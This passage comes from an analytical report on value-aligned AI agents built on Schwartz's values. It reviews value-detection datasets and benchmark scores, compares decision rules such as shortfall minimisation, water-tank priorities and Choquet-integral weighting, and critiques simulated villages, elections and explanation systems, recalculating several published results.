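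Three crowdworkers labelled each argument by answering a yes-or-no question about each of the 54 values. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), the labellers of the original 5,270 arguments all had a Western background and spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per question. A program called MACE merged the three sets of answers into one. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues then checked 727 arguments themselves, including all the religious sayings and newspaper editorials, as well as arguments for which MACE rated yes and no almost equally likely.

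This collection was the basis of SemEval-2023 Task 4, a competition in which 39 teams tried to detect the 20 categories. The winner combined twelve language models and reached an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.42 for a fine-tuned BERT.

### News and manifestos

A year later, the organisers ran a harder competition with the Touché24-ValueEval collection, described in *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024). It contains 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. The labels cover Schwartz's nineteen values and record whether a sentence presents each value as attained or constrained. For example, a sentence about something becoming safer presents security as attained.

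More than 70 people who study values labelled the sentences. A leader for each language trained the labellers, discussed the sentences they disagreed on, and settled on the final labels. Before these discussions, agreement was 0.546 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.367 for German to 0.696 for Greek. Kiesel and colleagues consider this sufficient, but it means even specialists often disagreed about which value a sentence expressed.

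The language teams also labelled at very different rates, finding a value in 86 per cent of Hebrew sentences but only 30 per cent of French ones. The texts may differ, but Legkas and colleagues think that the teams also had different labelling styles, and slides by the organisers, Touché (2024), list differences between the teams' labels as a challenge. If so, a detector trained on this collection partly learns how readily each team applied labels.

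Legkas and colleagues won the competition with a fine-tuned model that has a separate set of final layers for each language, so it can learn to predict values more often in Hebrew than in French. Along with each sentence, the model receives the two before it and the values found in them, because the human labellers had seen the whole text.

| System in the 2024 competition | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Legkas and colleagues, fine-tuned on all nine languages | 0.39 |
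| Second-placed team, also fine-tuned on all nine | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with definitions and no examples | 0.25 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on English translations | 0.24 |
| Winner of the 2023 competition, not retrained | 0.20 |
| Random guessing | 0.06 |

The 2023 winner's score fell from 0.56 on arguments to 0.20 on news and manifestos, which shows that a detector can do much worse on a new kind of text. Part of the fall reflects a harder task, since a BERT model trained on the new data scored 0.24, down from 0.42 on the old data. But the 2023 winner went from well above BERT to slightly below it, so much of what it had learned about arguments did not help with the new texts. Kiesel and colleagues conclude that detectors do not yet work reliably across all kinds of text.

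Teams did much better at deciding whether a value was attained or constrained, with a best F1 of 0.83 against 0.52 for random guessing. However, the organisers scored this decision only for values that were actually in the sentence. A working detector would first have to find the values, and any errors in finding them would add to the errors in this decision.

### How Value Lens compares

De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues tested Value Lens on Touché24-ValueEval too, using the language model Llama 4 Scout. They count 59,662 texts in the collection, which includes only the training and validation sentences because the organisers did not release the test labels. They also report results for a BERT-based detector that García-Rodríguez, Karanik and Pina-Zapata published in 2025.

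| | Value Lens | BERT-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, pooled | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Recall, pooled | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Micro F1 | 0.328 | 0.307 |
| Macro F1 | 0.301 | 0.232 |

The two detectors have similar micro F1 scores but make different mistakes. Value Lens finds about half of the labelled values, but three out of four values it reports do not match the human labels. The BERT-based detector is right more often when it reports a value, but it misses three out of four labelled values. An agent using Value Lens would often act on values that an action does not serve, while one using the BERT-based detector would often overlook values that the action does serve. The larger gap in macro F1 suggests that Value Lens detects rare values better, since a trained classifier has few examples of them to learn from.

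In a table of micro F1 scores, De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues also list the 2024 winner at 0.39 and Value Lens at 0.328. The comparison is flawed because the winner's score is a macro F1 on the official test set of 14,569 sentences, while Value Lens was run on 7,600 texts from the validation set, which has 14,904 sentences.

The difference in texts may have helped Value Lens. About half of the training and validation sentences have a value label, so a validation set of 14,904 sentences should contain about 7,660 with at least one label. That is close to 7,600, which suggests the team may have left out the sentences without values. If so, Value Lens had fewer opportunities to report a value where there was none.

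The winner's published macro average is also higher than the mean of its nineteen scores, at 0.39 rather than 0.36. This is probably not a misprint, because the published totals for the second-placed team and the BERT baseline are also slightly higher than the means of their scores. The organisers may have averaged precision and recall over the values and then calculated F1 from those two averages, which can give a much higher number. Suppose a detector has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 for one value, and the reverse for another. The F1 for each value is 0.33, so the mean F1 is also 0.33, but precision and recall both average 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6.

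Value Lens's macro F1 of 0.301 is the unweighted mean of its nineteen F1 scores. Calculating F1 from its average precision (0.32) and average recall (0.40) instead gives 0.36.

| Method of averaging | 2024 winner | Value Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the nineteen F1 scores | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| F1 of average precision and average recall | 0.39 (if the organisers used this method) | 0.36 |

The winner scores higher than Value Lens by 0.06 or 0.03, depending on the method, though the two systems were tested on different texts. Value Lens does well for a program that was not trained on labelled examples.

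The scores for separate values vary far more than the averages do:

| Value | Share of sentences | 2024 winner | Value Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 2.1% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Tradition | 1.3% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Conformity–rules | 6.1% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Achievement | 6.3% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Hedonism | 0.8% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Power–dominance | 4.5% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Security–societal | 8.6% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
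| Universalism–concern | 4.8% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Benevolence–caring | 2.2% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Power–resources | 5.0% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Self-direction–action | 3.5% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Face | 1.8% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Self-direction–thought | 1.2% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 1.9% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Stimulation | 2.6% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Universalism–tolerance | 1.0% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
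| Security–personal | 2.0% | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Rarity explains some of the low scores, especially the winner's failure to detect humility at all. It cannot explain all of them, because universalism–nature and security–personal are about equally common, yet Value Lens scores 0.69 on the first and 0.10 on the second. Vocabulary probably matters too, since sentences about nature tend to mention forests, emissions or the climate, while sentences about housing, illness, crime or wages can all concern a person's safety.

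In the fishing village, a detector might therefore detect the value behind a fisherman's decision to throw back undersized fish to protect the stock, but miss the value behind another's decision to stay ashore because his boat leaks. A designer can check the table before relying on a detector for a particular value.

All these scores come from language models well behind today's best, so they are a poor guide to what a prompted model can do now. A stronger model would probably find more of the values. But it cannot fully match labels on which specialists disagreed, and some of its apparent mistakes will be defensible readings. F1 also penalises confusing neighbouring values as much as confusing opposite ones.

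### From sentences to actions

A detector with a perfect score on these collections could still mislabel actions, because expressing a value in words is different from promoting it through action. If a mayor tells a meeting that nothing matters more than the fishermen's safety, the detector could label this as promoting security when the mayor has so far only expressed that value. It could also miss that a fisherman promotes security by checking his crew's life jackets every morning, because he says nothing about safety.

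Value Lens's intensity scale makes this difference larger, because the ratings depend on emphasis, emotional tone and repetition. Value Lens would rate a passionate speech in favour of charity as strongly supporting benevolence, but might rate a plain record that a widow gave half her savings to the school as only mildly supporting it. An agent that used these ratings to measure how far an action promotes a value would prefer the speech to the gift. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues report how well Value Lens detects values, but not how accurate its intensity ratings are.

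The attained and constrained labels in Touché24-ValueEval come closer to promotion and demotion, since they concern what happens to a value. But they also apply to events that nobody chose, such as a storm that wrecks the fishing boats, which constrains security without anyone demoting it. The labels also record results rather than purposes.

Arguments are better in this respect because a premise gives a reason for doing something. Even so, the labels identify the value the argument appeals to, which may not be the speaker's own. The argument for helping the poor appeals to benevolence and universalism, but someone who wants praise for his generosity could make it too.

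The situations in ValueNet describe ordinary behaviour, but they average only 12 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room to explain why the person acted. The labels will therefore often reflect only what the behaviour usually implies about a person's values.

There is some evidence that a detector trained on ValueNet can help predict actions. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value*, used one to predict what a character in a text adventure game would do next. Their program first ranked the possible actions by how well they fitted the situation. The detector then scored the top three on Schwartz's ten values, and the program reordered them by comparing these scores with those for the character's description. Accuracy rose from 54.5 to 56.4 per cent in one test, and from 55.4 to 57.5 per cent in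 another with unfamiliar settings. People scored 62.0 and 71.9 per cent on the same tests. The value scores therefore helped a little in matching actions to characters.

The wording of the description is a further difficulty. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez hope that a detector will remove the bias of a human labeller. But somebody still has to write the description, and the same donation could appear in any of these forms:

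- "She donates to the council."
- "She donates to the council so that poorer children can go to school."
- "She gives up a week's income to the council."

The first description gives little indication of the value, the second almost names it as universalism, and the third emphasises how much wealth the action costs. The designer's choice of wording therefore largely determines the label. This bias may also be harder to notice than in a hand-drawn tree, where anyone can see that the modeller put "donate to council" under tradition.

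Designers can reduce the problem by describing every action in the same way, using a fixed form that gives the person's role, the action, its purpose and its known effects. They can then change only the purpose of an action and check whether the scores change as they should.

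## Choosing an action once its values are known

Most actions advance some values and set back others, so an agent that knows which values each action serves still needs a rule for choosing. The meal robot of Cranefield and colleagues picks the plan that leaves the smallest shortfall between its user's values and their targets, which requires points for every effect of a plan. The villagers of Heidari and colleagues serve whichever value most needs attention, which requires only a link between an action and a value. The voting agents of Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez weigh all the values an option promotes against all those it demotes, which requires a score for each of nineteen values.

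### Minimising the shortfalls

Cranefield and colleagues give every value v a fixed target T(v) and a value state S(v), a number for how well the value is currently satisfied. If nothing promotes the value, its state falls over time at a rate the designer chooses. For example, somebody who has gone without coffee for a long time has a low state for hedonism, which makes coffee more urgent.

The current importance of a value depends on how far it is below its target and on its salience, sal(v, g), a weight that the designer gives the value for the goal g:

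current importance = sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})².

For each plan, the agent adds the plan's effects to the value states, works out the current importance of each value, and sums the results. It then chooses the plan with the lowest sum.

A value at or above its target contributes nothing to the sum, so raising it further does not change the result. Squaring the shortfalls gives extra weight to the values furthest below their targets. One value that is 80 points short contributes 6,400, while two values that are each 40 points short contribute 3,200 in total.

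A plan's effects are the sum of the effects of its steps, and the steps depend on one another. For example, a robot that has chosen toast can't then serve pizza. Cranefield and colleagues therefore turn the whole goal-plan tree into a set of constraints and use a standard solver to find the best consistent combination of choices. The meal problem has 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver solved it in about a quarter of a second.

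When an effect depends on chance, the program uses its expected value. The robot can walk to the local pizzeria only in good weather, which has a 50 per cent probability. Otherwise it drives. Walking adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability, while driving adds nothing to health and 7 to sustainability, so on average the trip adds 2 to health and 8.5 to sustainability. Eating the pizza subtracts 5 from health, so the net change in health is −3.

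In the main test case, all four values have equal salience and a target of 100. The user's value states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The table applies the published formula to each meal and, for comparison, to serving nothing. Desire adds nothing to any total because it stays above its target in every row.

| Choice | Change in desire, health, wealth, sustainability | Squared shortfalls in health, wealth, sustainability | Total |
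|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10, +10, −7, +15 | 1,600 + 729 + 4,225 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5, −10, −1, +20 | 3,600 + 441 + 3,600 | 7,641 |
| No meal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2,500 + 400 + 6,400 | 9,300 |
| Local pizza | +20, −3, −20, +8.5 | 2,809 + 1,600 + 5,112 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from the multinational | +20, −5, −10, −5 | 3,025 + 900 + 7,225 | 11,150 |

The robot should serve the frozen meal because it has the lowest total. But Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza, which by their own figures is worse than serving nothing.

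The solver presumably chose the local pizza because it used a formula or figures that differ from the printed ones. Different saliences would not explain the choice, because the frozen meal beats the local pizza on health, wealth and sustainability, and the pizza's only advantage is in desire, which is already above its target. Replacing the square with another function would not explain it either, as long as larger shortfalls count for more. If the solver had maximised the sum by mistake, it would have chosen the multinational's pizza. The local pizza would win only if desire started at about −63 or lower instead of 110.

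Two of the other reported results do fit the formula. The frozen meal wins when all four values are equally important at that moment, and toast wins when wealth overrides everything else, because it costs only 1 point. Cranefield and colleagues also report that the multinational's pizza wins when wealth matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter at all, and they credit its low cost. This result is doubtful. The multinational's pizza is cheaper than the local pizza, but the frozen meal is cheaper still and better for health, so the pizza could beat it only if the user wanted pizza badly. Anyone who programs this rule should therefore test the program against the recalculated totals, not the published choices.

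The rule still lets priorities change over time as values are satisfied, as its designers wanted. If the value states don't decay and the user has no income, the robot starts from the same test case and serves the frozen meal four times in a row. By then health has risen to 90 and sustainability to 80, while wealth has fallen to 52, and the robot switches to toast.

*A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* borrows the idea of value states and lets other agents change them. For example, a person who cares about the environment loses satisfaction when anyone pollutes, not only when she does. A robot that tracked only the effects of its own plans would miss such losses.

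### Filling the emptiest tank

Heidari and colleagues picture each value as a tank of water, an idea they took from a simulation of overcrowding by Dörner and others. The water level λ runs from 0 to 100 and shows how far the value has lately been satisfied. It drains by 5 every tick, the model's unit of time, and there are four ticks in a month. The importance of the value, τ, marks the level that the villager wants to maintain. The priority of the value is the gap between the two as a percentage of τ:

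ρ = 100 × (τ − λ) / τ.

The priority is 0 when the water is at the desired level, 100 when the tank is empty, and negative when there is more water than the villager needs.

An action done for the sake of a value raises that value's tank by (100 − τ) × σ, where σ is larger for weightier actions. Deciding about a donation or attending an event has a σ of 0.2, a job has 1, and organising an event has 2. Because 100 − τ is smaller for more important values, their tanks fill more slowly, and a villager has to act on them more often.

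| Importance of the value | Donation or attending an event | Job | Organising an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +16 | +80 | +160 (more than the tank holds) |
| 50 | +10 | +50 | +100 |
| 80 | +4 | +20 | +40 |

At an importance of 80, a donation adds 4 while the tank loses 5 each tick, so the level drops even if a villager donates at every opportunity. Such small actions can sustain a value by themselves only if its importance is 75 or less. Villagers choose a job once a month, so at an importance of 80 the job adds 20 in the time the tank loses 20, and the level holds steady. Villagers can also combine small actions. A villager who attends an event and refuses to donate, both for the sake of power, gains 8 per tick and loses 5.

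The formula fails when a value's importance is 100. Heidari and colleagues intend this setting to mean that the villager tries to satisfy the value constantly, but 100 − τ is then 0, so no action adds water to the tank, which empties and stays empty.

A villager with two values, universalism and power, might take turns between them. Her universalism has an importance of 70 and a level of 35, so its priority is 50. Her power has an importance of 20 and a level of 14, so its priority is 30. She therefore acts for universalism and donates to the council, which raises its level by 6. After the drain, universalism is at 36 and power at 9, and their priorities are 49 and 55. In the next tick she acts for power and keeps her money, which raises its level by 16. If donations are the only decision she faces, she then donates for three ticks before power comes first again. This assumes that she responds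 to small differences in priority. Heidari and colleagues let the modeller set a margin within which two priorities count as equal. When they do, the villager considers actions that serve either value.

Heidari and colleagues write that the villager serves the value with the highest priority, but their printed formula selects the value with the lowest. Under that formula, she would instead start with power, because 30 is less than 50, and would go on keeping her money while her universalism tank emptied. The formula is almost certainly a mistake, because it contradicts the sentences on either side of it.

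Choosing a value narrows the possible actions but does not determine which one to take. If universalism comes first, the job tree still includes fishing, becoming captain and caring for the elderly. The choice among them depends on goals, norms and practical limits, such as whether there is a vacancy.

### The two fishing villages

Heidari and colleagues ran the village simulation with two sets of value importances and plotted 1,000 ticks, or about 21 years, of each run. Tradition and self-direction each had an importance of 50 in both sets.

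| | Power village | Universalism village |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of power and universalism | 80 and 30 | 20 and 70 |
| Fishing | Fewer fishers | Nearly always as many fishers and captains as the village allows |
| Other work | More people work outside the village than in the factory | Numbers shift back and forth between the factory and outside work |
| Events | As many commercial events as the village allows, all the time | Some commercial events, enough to satisfy power |
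| Donations | Enough to satisfy universalism | A main way of satisfying universalism, along with jobs |

Villagers work at the factory out of tradition and outside the village out of self-direction, and these two values are equally important in both villages. But fewer people fish in the power village, so the factory has less fish to process and fewer vacancies. People who can't find work in the village look for it elsewhere.

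Heidari and colleagues describe their validation as qualitative, following Mercuur, who considers a qualitative model valid if it reproduces the relations between variables. But most of the relations in the table follow directly from the value trees. Universalists, for example, become fishers because the modellers put fishing under universalism. The modellers didn't link power directly to outside work, so that result could have been different, but they did program the economy that produced it. They also don't compare either village with a real one. The runs can therefore show that the mechanism works as intended and that values can have indirect effects on employment, but not that real villages behave this way.

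The model may even have reversed one of the expected relations. Heidari and colleagues suggest, for example, that in a valid model a society that cares more about universalism should be less likely to harm the environment. Yet their universalist villagers fish as much as they can, because the model treats fishing as a way to connect with nature. The published graphs don't include the fish stock, so readers can't tell whether the villagers depleted it.

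*Fishery village with values*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, studied a similar village in Iceland. In its simulation, villagers could satisfy their most important value through their jobs and other values in their free time. But the model had no norms or goals, and villagers ran out of money and could then no longer satisfy their values. The water-tank rule has the same weakness on its own, because running out of money does not change any value's priority. The later filters have to stop a villager from giving away money she needs for food.

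### Weighing groups of values

The simplest way to consider all the values at once is a weighted sum, in which the agent multiplies how much an action promotes each value by that value's importance and adds up the results. But power and achievement share a motive, so a job that offers both would get credit twice for much the same thing. Marcelo Karanik and colleagues address this problem in *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024) by giving the agent a weight for every group of values as well as for each single value. They illustrate the method with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez extended the model from ten values to nineteen and allowed actions to demote values as well as promote them.

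To calculate the weight of a group, their program adds up the importance of its values and then makes a correction for every pair:

correction = c × importance of one value × importance of the other.

The interaction coefficient c depends on where the two values lie on the value circle:

- It is −0.25 if they belong to the same higher-order group, as power and achievement do.
- It is 0 if they belong to adjacent groups, as power and security do.
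- It is +0.25 if they belong to opposite groups, as power and universalism do.

Hedonism, face and humility each lie between two groups of values. The program assigns −0.25 when one of them is paired with a value from either of those two groups, and +0.25 when it is paired with a value from the other two.

Suppose an agent cares about only three values: power (0.6), achievement (0.5) and universalism (0.4). The last column of the table shows each weight divided by the weight of all three values together, so that the full set has a weight of 1.

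| Group | Sum of importance | Correction | Weight | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.6 | none | 0.600 | 0.39 |
| Achievement | 0.5 | none | 0.500 | 0.33 |
| Universalism | 0.4 | none | 0.400 | 0.26 |
| Power and achievement | 1.1 | −0.075 | 1.025 | 0.67 |
| Power and universalism | 1.0 | +0.060 | 1.060 | 0.69 |
| Achievement and universalism | 0.9 | +0.050 | 0.950 | 0.62 |
| All three | 1.5 | +0.035 | 1.535 | 1.00 |

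Achievement matters more to this agent than universalism does, but power and universalism together weigh more than power and achievement together.

The agent combines these weights with an action's promotion scores by means of the Choquet integral, a kind of average that works with groups. It starts with the amount by which the action promotes every value, then moves up to the values that the action promotes more strongly. Suppose that becoming mayor promotes power by 0.9, achievement by 0.5 and universalism by 0.2:

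1. The job promotes all three values by at least 0.2, which contributes 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20.
2. It promotes power and achievement by a further 0.3, which contributes 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.20.
3. It promotes power alone by a further 0.4, which contributes 0.4 × 0.39 = 0.16.

The total is 0.56. Without the corrections, the Choquet integral would be an ordinary weighted average, and the total would be 0.58.

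The corrections are small here, but they can reverse a choice. Suppose one job promotes power and achievement by 0.8 each, and another promotes power and universalism by 0.8 each. A weighted average scores the first job higher, by 0.59 to 0.53, but the Choquet integral scores the second higher, by 0.55 to 0.53.

If an action also demotes values, the agent calculates a separate integral for those and subtracts it. A donation that promotes universalism by 0.8 and demotes power by 0.3 scores 0.8 × 0.26 − 0.3 × 0.39, or about 0.09. The score is positive, so the agent approves of donating. An agent that must choose one action takes the highest-scoring one, while an agent that can take several may accept every action with a positive score.

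With nineteen values, the negative corrections can add up in a crowded part of the circle until a group's weight falls when a value joins it. An action could then score lower for promoting an extra value. For example, if an agent gave an importance of 1 to humility, both kinds of benevolence and all three kinds of universalism, the last of these six to join would add 1 to the group's weight but subtract 5 × 0.25, or 1.25. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez prevent this by requiring the importances of the parts of one original value to total at most 1. An agent could therefore give universalism–nature 0.5 only if concern and tolerance together had no more than 0.5.

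### The simulated British election

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez tested the rule in their simulated election between Labour and the Conservatives. They used a text detector to score a summary of each party's ideology. They based the importance of each value to the left-wing agent on published correlations between Schwartz's values and voting for the centre-left, and assumed the opposite correlations for the right-wing agent.

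| | Alignment with Labour | Alignment with the Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing agent | 0.0727 | 0.0265 |
| Right-wing agent | 0.0636 | 0.0924 |

Each agent favours the expected party, though the right-wing agent does so by a smaller margin (0.029 against 0.046).

The researchers then created 100 variations of each agent by randomly changing every importance by up to 0.1 plus a tenth of its original size, so an importance of 0.5 could change by up to 0.15. The variations voted the same way as the original agent in 98 per cent of cases. In a second simulation, 250 agents had random importances that followed the order of the value circle. Agents that leaned towards self-transcendence tended to vote Labour, and those that leaned towards self-enhancement tended to vote Conservative.

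The 98 per cent measures how well the choice withstands small changes in importance, not how well the model predicts real votes. The researchers built the agents from what was already known about left-wing and right-wing voters, so the agents' votes are unsurprising. Real voters differ by much more than these small changes, and in the Italian election discussed earlier their values were only weakly related to their votes. The simulation also includes no comparison with a plain weighted sum, so the corrections for pairs of values may not have changed any votes.

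Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez point out a fault in their second simulation. The detector found some values that the Conservative text demotes but none that the Labour text demotes. Demotion can only lower a party's score, so Labour had an advantage, and agents without a clear ideology tended to vote for it. The imbalance in detected demotions could reflect a real difference between the texts, but the researchers treat it as a reason to improve the detector.

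### Whether opposed values deserve extra weight

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez justify both corrections by what an agent is likely to prefer. Someone who values power probably values achievement too, so that pair should weigh less than the sum of its parts. The same person is unlikely to value universalism, so power and universalism together should weigh more than their sum. The reduction makes sense because power and achievement overlap, but the increase is harder to defend, since a combination of values can be rare without being worth more to the few people who have it.

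In Schwartz's theory, "conflict" has two meanings, and neither implies a bonus. One is a pattern in people's priorities, where those who prize universalism tend to care less about power. *Human Values Matter* (2026) uses Schwartz's circle of values in this sense. It uses published correlations to classify values as compatible or opposing, then tests whether changing one value in a language-model agent moves the others in the predicted direction. But an agent's importances already reflect this pattern. If power has an importance of 0.9 and universalism 0.1, the bonus is only about 0.02. If both have 0.5, it is about 0.06. The bonus therefore makes the most difference for agents who care about both values, who are unusual according to the theory.

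The other kind of conflict arises from the consequences of actions. *Model vs. User* (2026) uses the circle this way in five test scenarios where pursuing universalism may limit power, or the reverse. These consequences belong in the promotion and demotion scores. If donating promotes universalism and demotes power, the two values go into separate integrals, so the bonus for the pair never applies to the donation. The same is true in Schwartz's money-sharing game, where cooperating promotes benevolence and demotes power. The bonus applies only when an action promotes both opposed values or demotes both, so it does not directly affect the trade-offs that the theory describes.

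The best argument for the bonus is that an action serving both values spares the agent from choosing between them. A villager who cares about power and universalism usually has to sacrifice one for the other. If being captain serves both, she may value it more than she values its two benefits separately. This is plausible, but Schwartz's theory doesn't include this claim about what people want. Researchers could test it by asking people who hold both values to compare a job that serves both with one that offers only power and achievement.

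The argument also assumes that some actions can promote both values. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* shows that certain pairs of values always conflict in its formal account. If power and universalism were such a pair, the bonus would never apply, but the oppositions in Schwartz's theory are only tendencies.

The coefficients also simplify the circle. Power and security are neighbours that share a motive, but they get no reduction for overlap because they belong to different higher-order groups, while tradition and security get one because both belong to conservation. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez do not derive the figure of 0.25 from data either. A designer who wants to correct for overlap could keep the reduction, base it on distance around the circle, and set the bonus to 0 until there is evidence for it.

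### Conflict, time and mistakes in the mapping

Under the water-tank rule, only an action's purpose counts, so the agent handles conflict between values by serving them at different times. A villager may therefore choose an action that seriously harms one value she cares about, even when a harmless alternative would serve the value she is trying to serve just as well.

The meal robot and the voting agents both take harm into account, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. The robot also ignores harm to any value that stays above its target. For example, a user whose desire is at 110 could lose 10 points of it without affecting the robot's choice. This is reasonable for meals, but a designer who wants an absolute minimum for something like safety would have to add it as a separate constraint.

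The voting agents have no memory, so if donating scores higher than keeping the money, an agent with fixed importances will donate every time it faces the same options, however often it has donated before. This works for a single decision such as a vote, but not for a simulated life in which people have to balance work, leisure and charity. A designer could give these agents a memory by recalculating the importance of each value from its shortfall before every choice.

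Detectors still mislabel many values, so it matters how much a wrong label affects the choice of action. For the meal robot, the effect depends on how neglected the value is. If the frozen meal added 7 to sustainability instead of 15, the robot would choose toast. But if the modeller's estimate of how much the user wants the frozen meal were off by 20 points, the robot would make the same choice, because desire would still be at its target.

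In the fishing village, a link between an action and a value either exists or doesn't, so a mistake has its full effect. If the modeller forgets to link donations to universalism, no villager will ever donate for that reason, however urgent universalism becomes. A false link can be harder to notice, because the tank levels make the value appear satisfied. Suppose a program wrongly puts factory work under universalism. A villager for whom universalism has an importance of 70 can then add 30 to her universalism tank by choosing the factory for the sake of that value, so she will donate less.

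The voting agents' scores change gradually with detection errors, but some errors have large effects. If the detector misses that a donation demotes power, the donation in the earlier example scores 0.21 instead of 0.09. The bonus for opposed values makes certain false detections worse. Suppose an option promotes only power, by 0.8, and scores 0.31. If the detector wrongly adds achievement at 0.8, the score rises to 0.53. If it wrongly adds universalism at 0.8, the score rises to 0.55, even though universalism matters less to this agent than achievement. A designer should have somebody check a text that appears to promote two opposed values, but the bonus gives that text more influence.

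Designers can test for these problems by changing each label or score by a plausible amount and running the choice again. If the agent picks the same action every time, a rough mapping is good enough for that decision. If the choice changes, a person should check the labels that changed it. If the agent uses shortfalls, that person should start with the labels for the most neglected values.

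## What agent models built on Schwartz's values have found

Agent models have shown that a few values can produce varied behaviour and explanations that people like. However, most modellers assume the links between actions and values. For example, a modeller decides that keeping money serves wealth, then studies how agents with that link behave. In a few recent projects, researchers have asked people to check the links or compared the agents' choices with human ones. The most carefully tested models often use values other than Schwartz's.

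### How much of the theory the models use

*A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (Morgan and Wyner, 2025) examined 57 articles about programs that use values to choose or justify actions. Many never define "value" and use the word as a placeholder for designers to fill in later. Others adopt Schwartz's theory, and the review cites five as examples.

Morgan and Wyner report that many articles use only some of Schwartz's ten values, though they don't count the articles. They name two exceptions that use all ten values and the relations between them. One is Oliva-Felipe and colleagues' model of decisions about water consumption. The other comes from Karanik's team. The voting agents use that team's weights for groups of values.

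Leaving values out of a model matters because Schwartz explains behaviour by trade-offs between values. If a model includes only power and hedonism, its agents can pursue wealth and status without giving up any value in the model, although Schwartz expects this pursuit to conflict with universalism and benevolence. With fewer values, the circle is also a weaker check on an agent's priorities, as in the fishing village.

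A short list can still be reasonable, since not every value is relevant to every decision. Schwartz excluded four values in the money-sharing game, but only after considering all ten. A modeller who starts with two values can't tell whether a third would have changed the result.

The review also shows how programs store the link between actions and values. Its table lists 36 articles that represent values as states or objects, often with a rule for which changes promote or demote each value. Another 12 use functions, which take an action or a possible future state and return a number for how well it serves a value. A function can score an action that nobody listed in advance if the program can predict the action's results. Morgan and Wyner found that the most common limitation in the articles was the amount of computation real settings would require. The second most common was doubt about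 whether a method would work outside its own example, partly because realistic scenarios and data are scarce.

### Simulated societies

The computer scientist Frank Dignum has worked on several simulations in which values help explain why people respond differently to the same situation. With Gennaro Di Tosto, he gave agents both values and drives. The two then worked with Francien Dechesne and Virginia Dignum to simulate the introduction of a smoking ban, and related a society's values to how far its members accept and obey the new norm. In 2020 Frank Dignum led ASSOCC, a simulation of the coronavirus crisis that combined the health, social and economic effects of government measures. Its agents have needs that grow more urgent over time until suitable activities satisfy them, much like the tanks in the fishing village.

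The modellers chose the links in all these simulations, so the results can show what would follow if the links were right, but not that they are right.

*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (2019), by Rijk Mercuur, Virginia Dignum and Catholijn Jonker, came closer to a test by comparing simulated agents with people playing the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. The agents valued only wealth, which Schwartz groups under power, and fairness, which is closest to universalism. The modellers assumed that a larger share serves wealth and a more equal division serves fairness.

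Agents with both values and norms reproduced human play better than the other types of agent compared, in that their average behaviour fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval for human behaviour more often. Mercuur and colleagues concluded that the stable part of an agent's behaviour comes from its values and the part that changes during the game comes from its norms.

This result supports the model as a whole more than any one link in it. A proposer who cares only about money may still offer nearly half because he expects the other player to reject a smaller offer, and his offer would look like fairness in the data. A model can therefore match the average offer and still assign the wrong purpose to many individual offers.

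*Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) addresses this difficulty for individual players. Its simulated player calculates one demand from the importance of its values and another, the norm, from the replies it has observed, then combines the two using a weight. Suppose its values give a demand of 60 coins out of 100, the norm is 50, and values have a weight of 0.7. If the player takes a weighted average, it demands 57. But a greedier player whose values give 64, and who weights values and norms equally, also demands 57. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to see how each player's demands change when other people's replies change.

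The "human" whose values the program estimates is also a simulated agent, so researchers can compare the estimates with the agent's true values, which they could not do with a person. But the simulated player is built to follow the model, while real players may have motives that the model omits.

### Explaining a choice by what the agent values

An agent that stores its values can use them to explain its actions. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people give three kinds of reason for their actions: beliefs, desires and "valuings", which express a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues built a program that gives the same kinds of reason. They took their representation of valuings from the meal robot.

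In their example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee. He can get bad free coffee from the kitchen if a staff card is available, decent free coffee from his colleague Ann's office if she is in, or very good coffee from a shop if he has money. The designers labelled each option with its quality, cost and distance. None of these is a Schwartz value, although cost is close to the specific value "wealth".

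To explain an action, the program searches the goal-plan tree for the conditions that made the action possible, the alternatives that were unavailable, and the available alternatives that the agent liked less. It then adds the goal and any later step for which the action was a preparation. For the question why the agent paid at the shop, it generated an explanation with four parts:

| Kind of reason | Wording in the explanation |
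|---|---|
| Belief | "I had Money" |
| Valuing | The shop "has the best quality of coffee (and that is the most important attribute)" |
| Link to a later step | "I needed to pay shop in order to getCoffee shop" |
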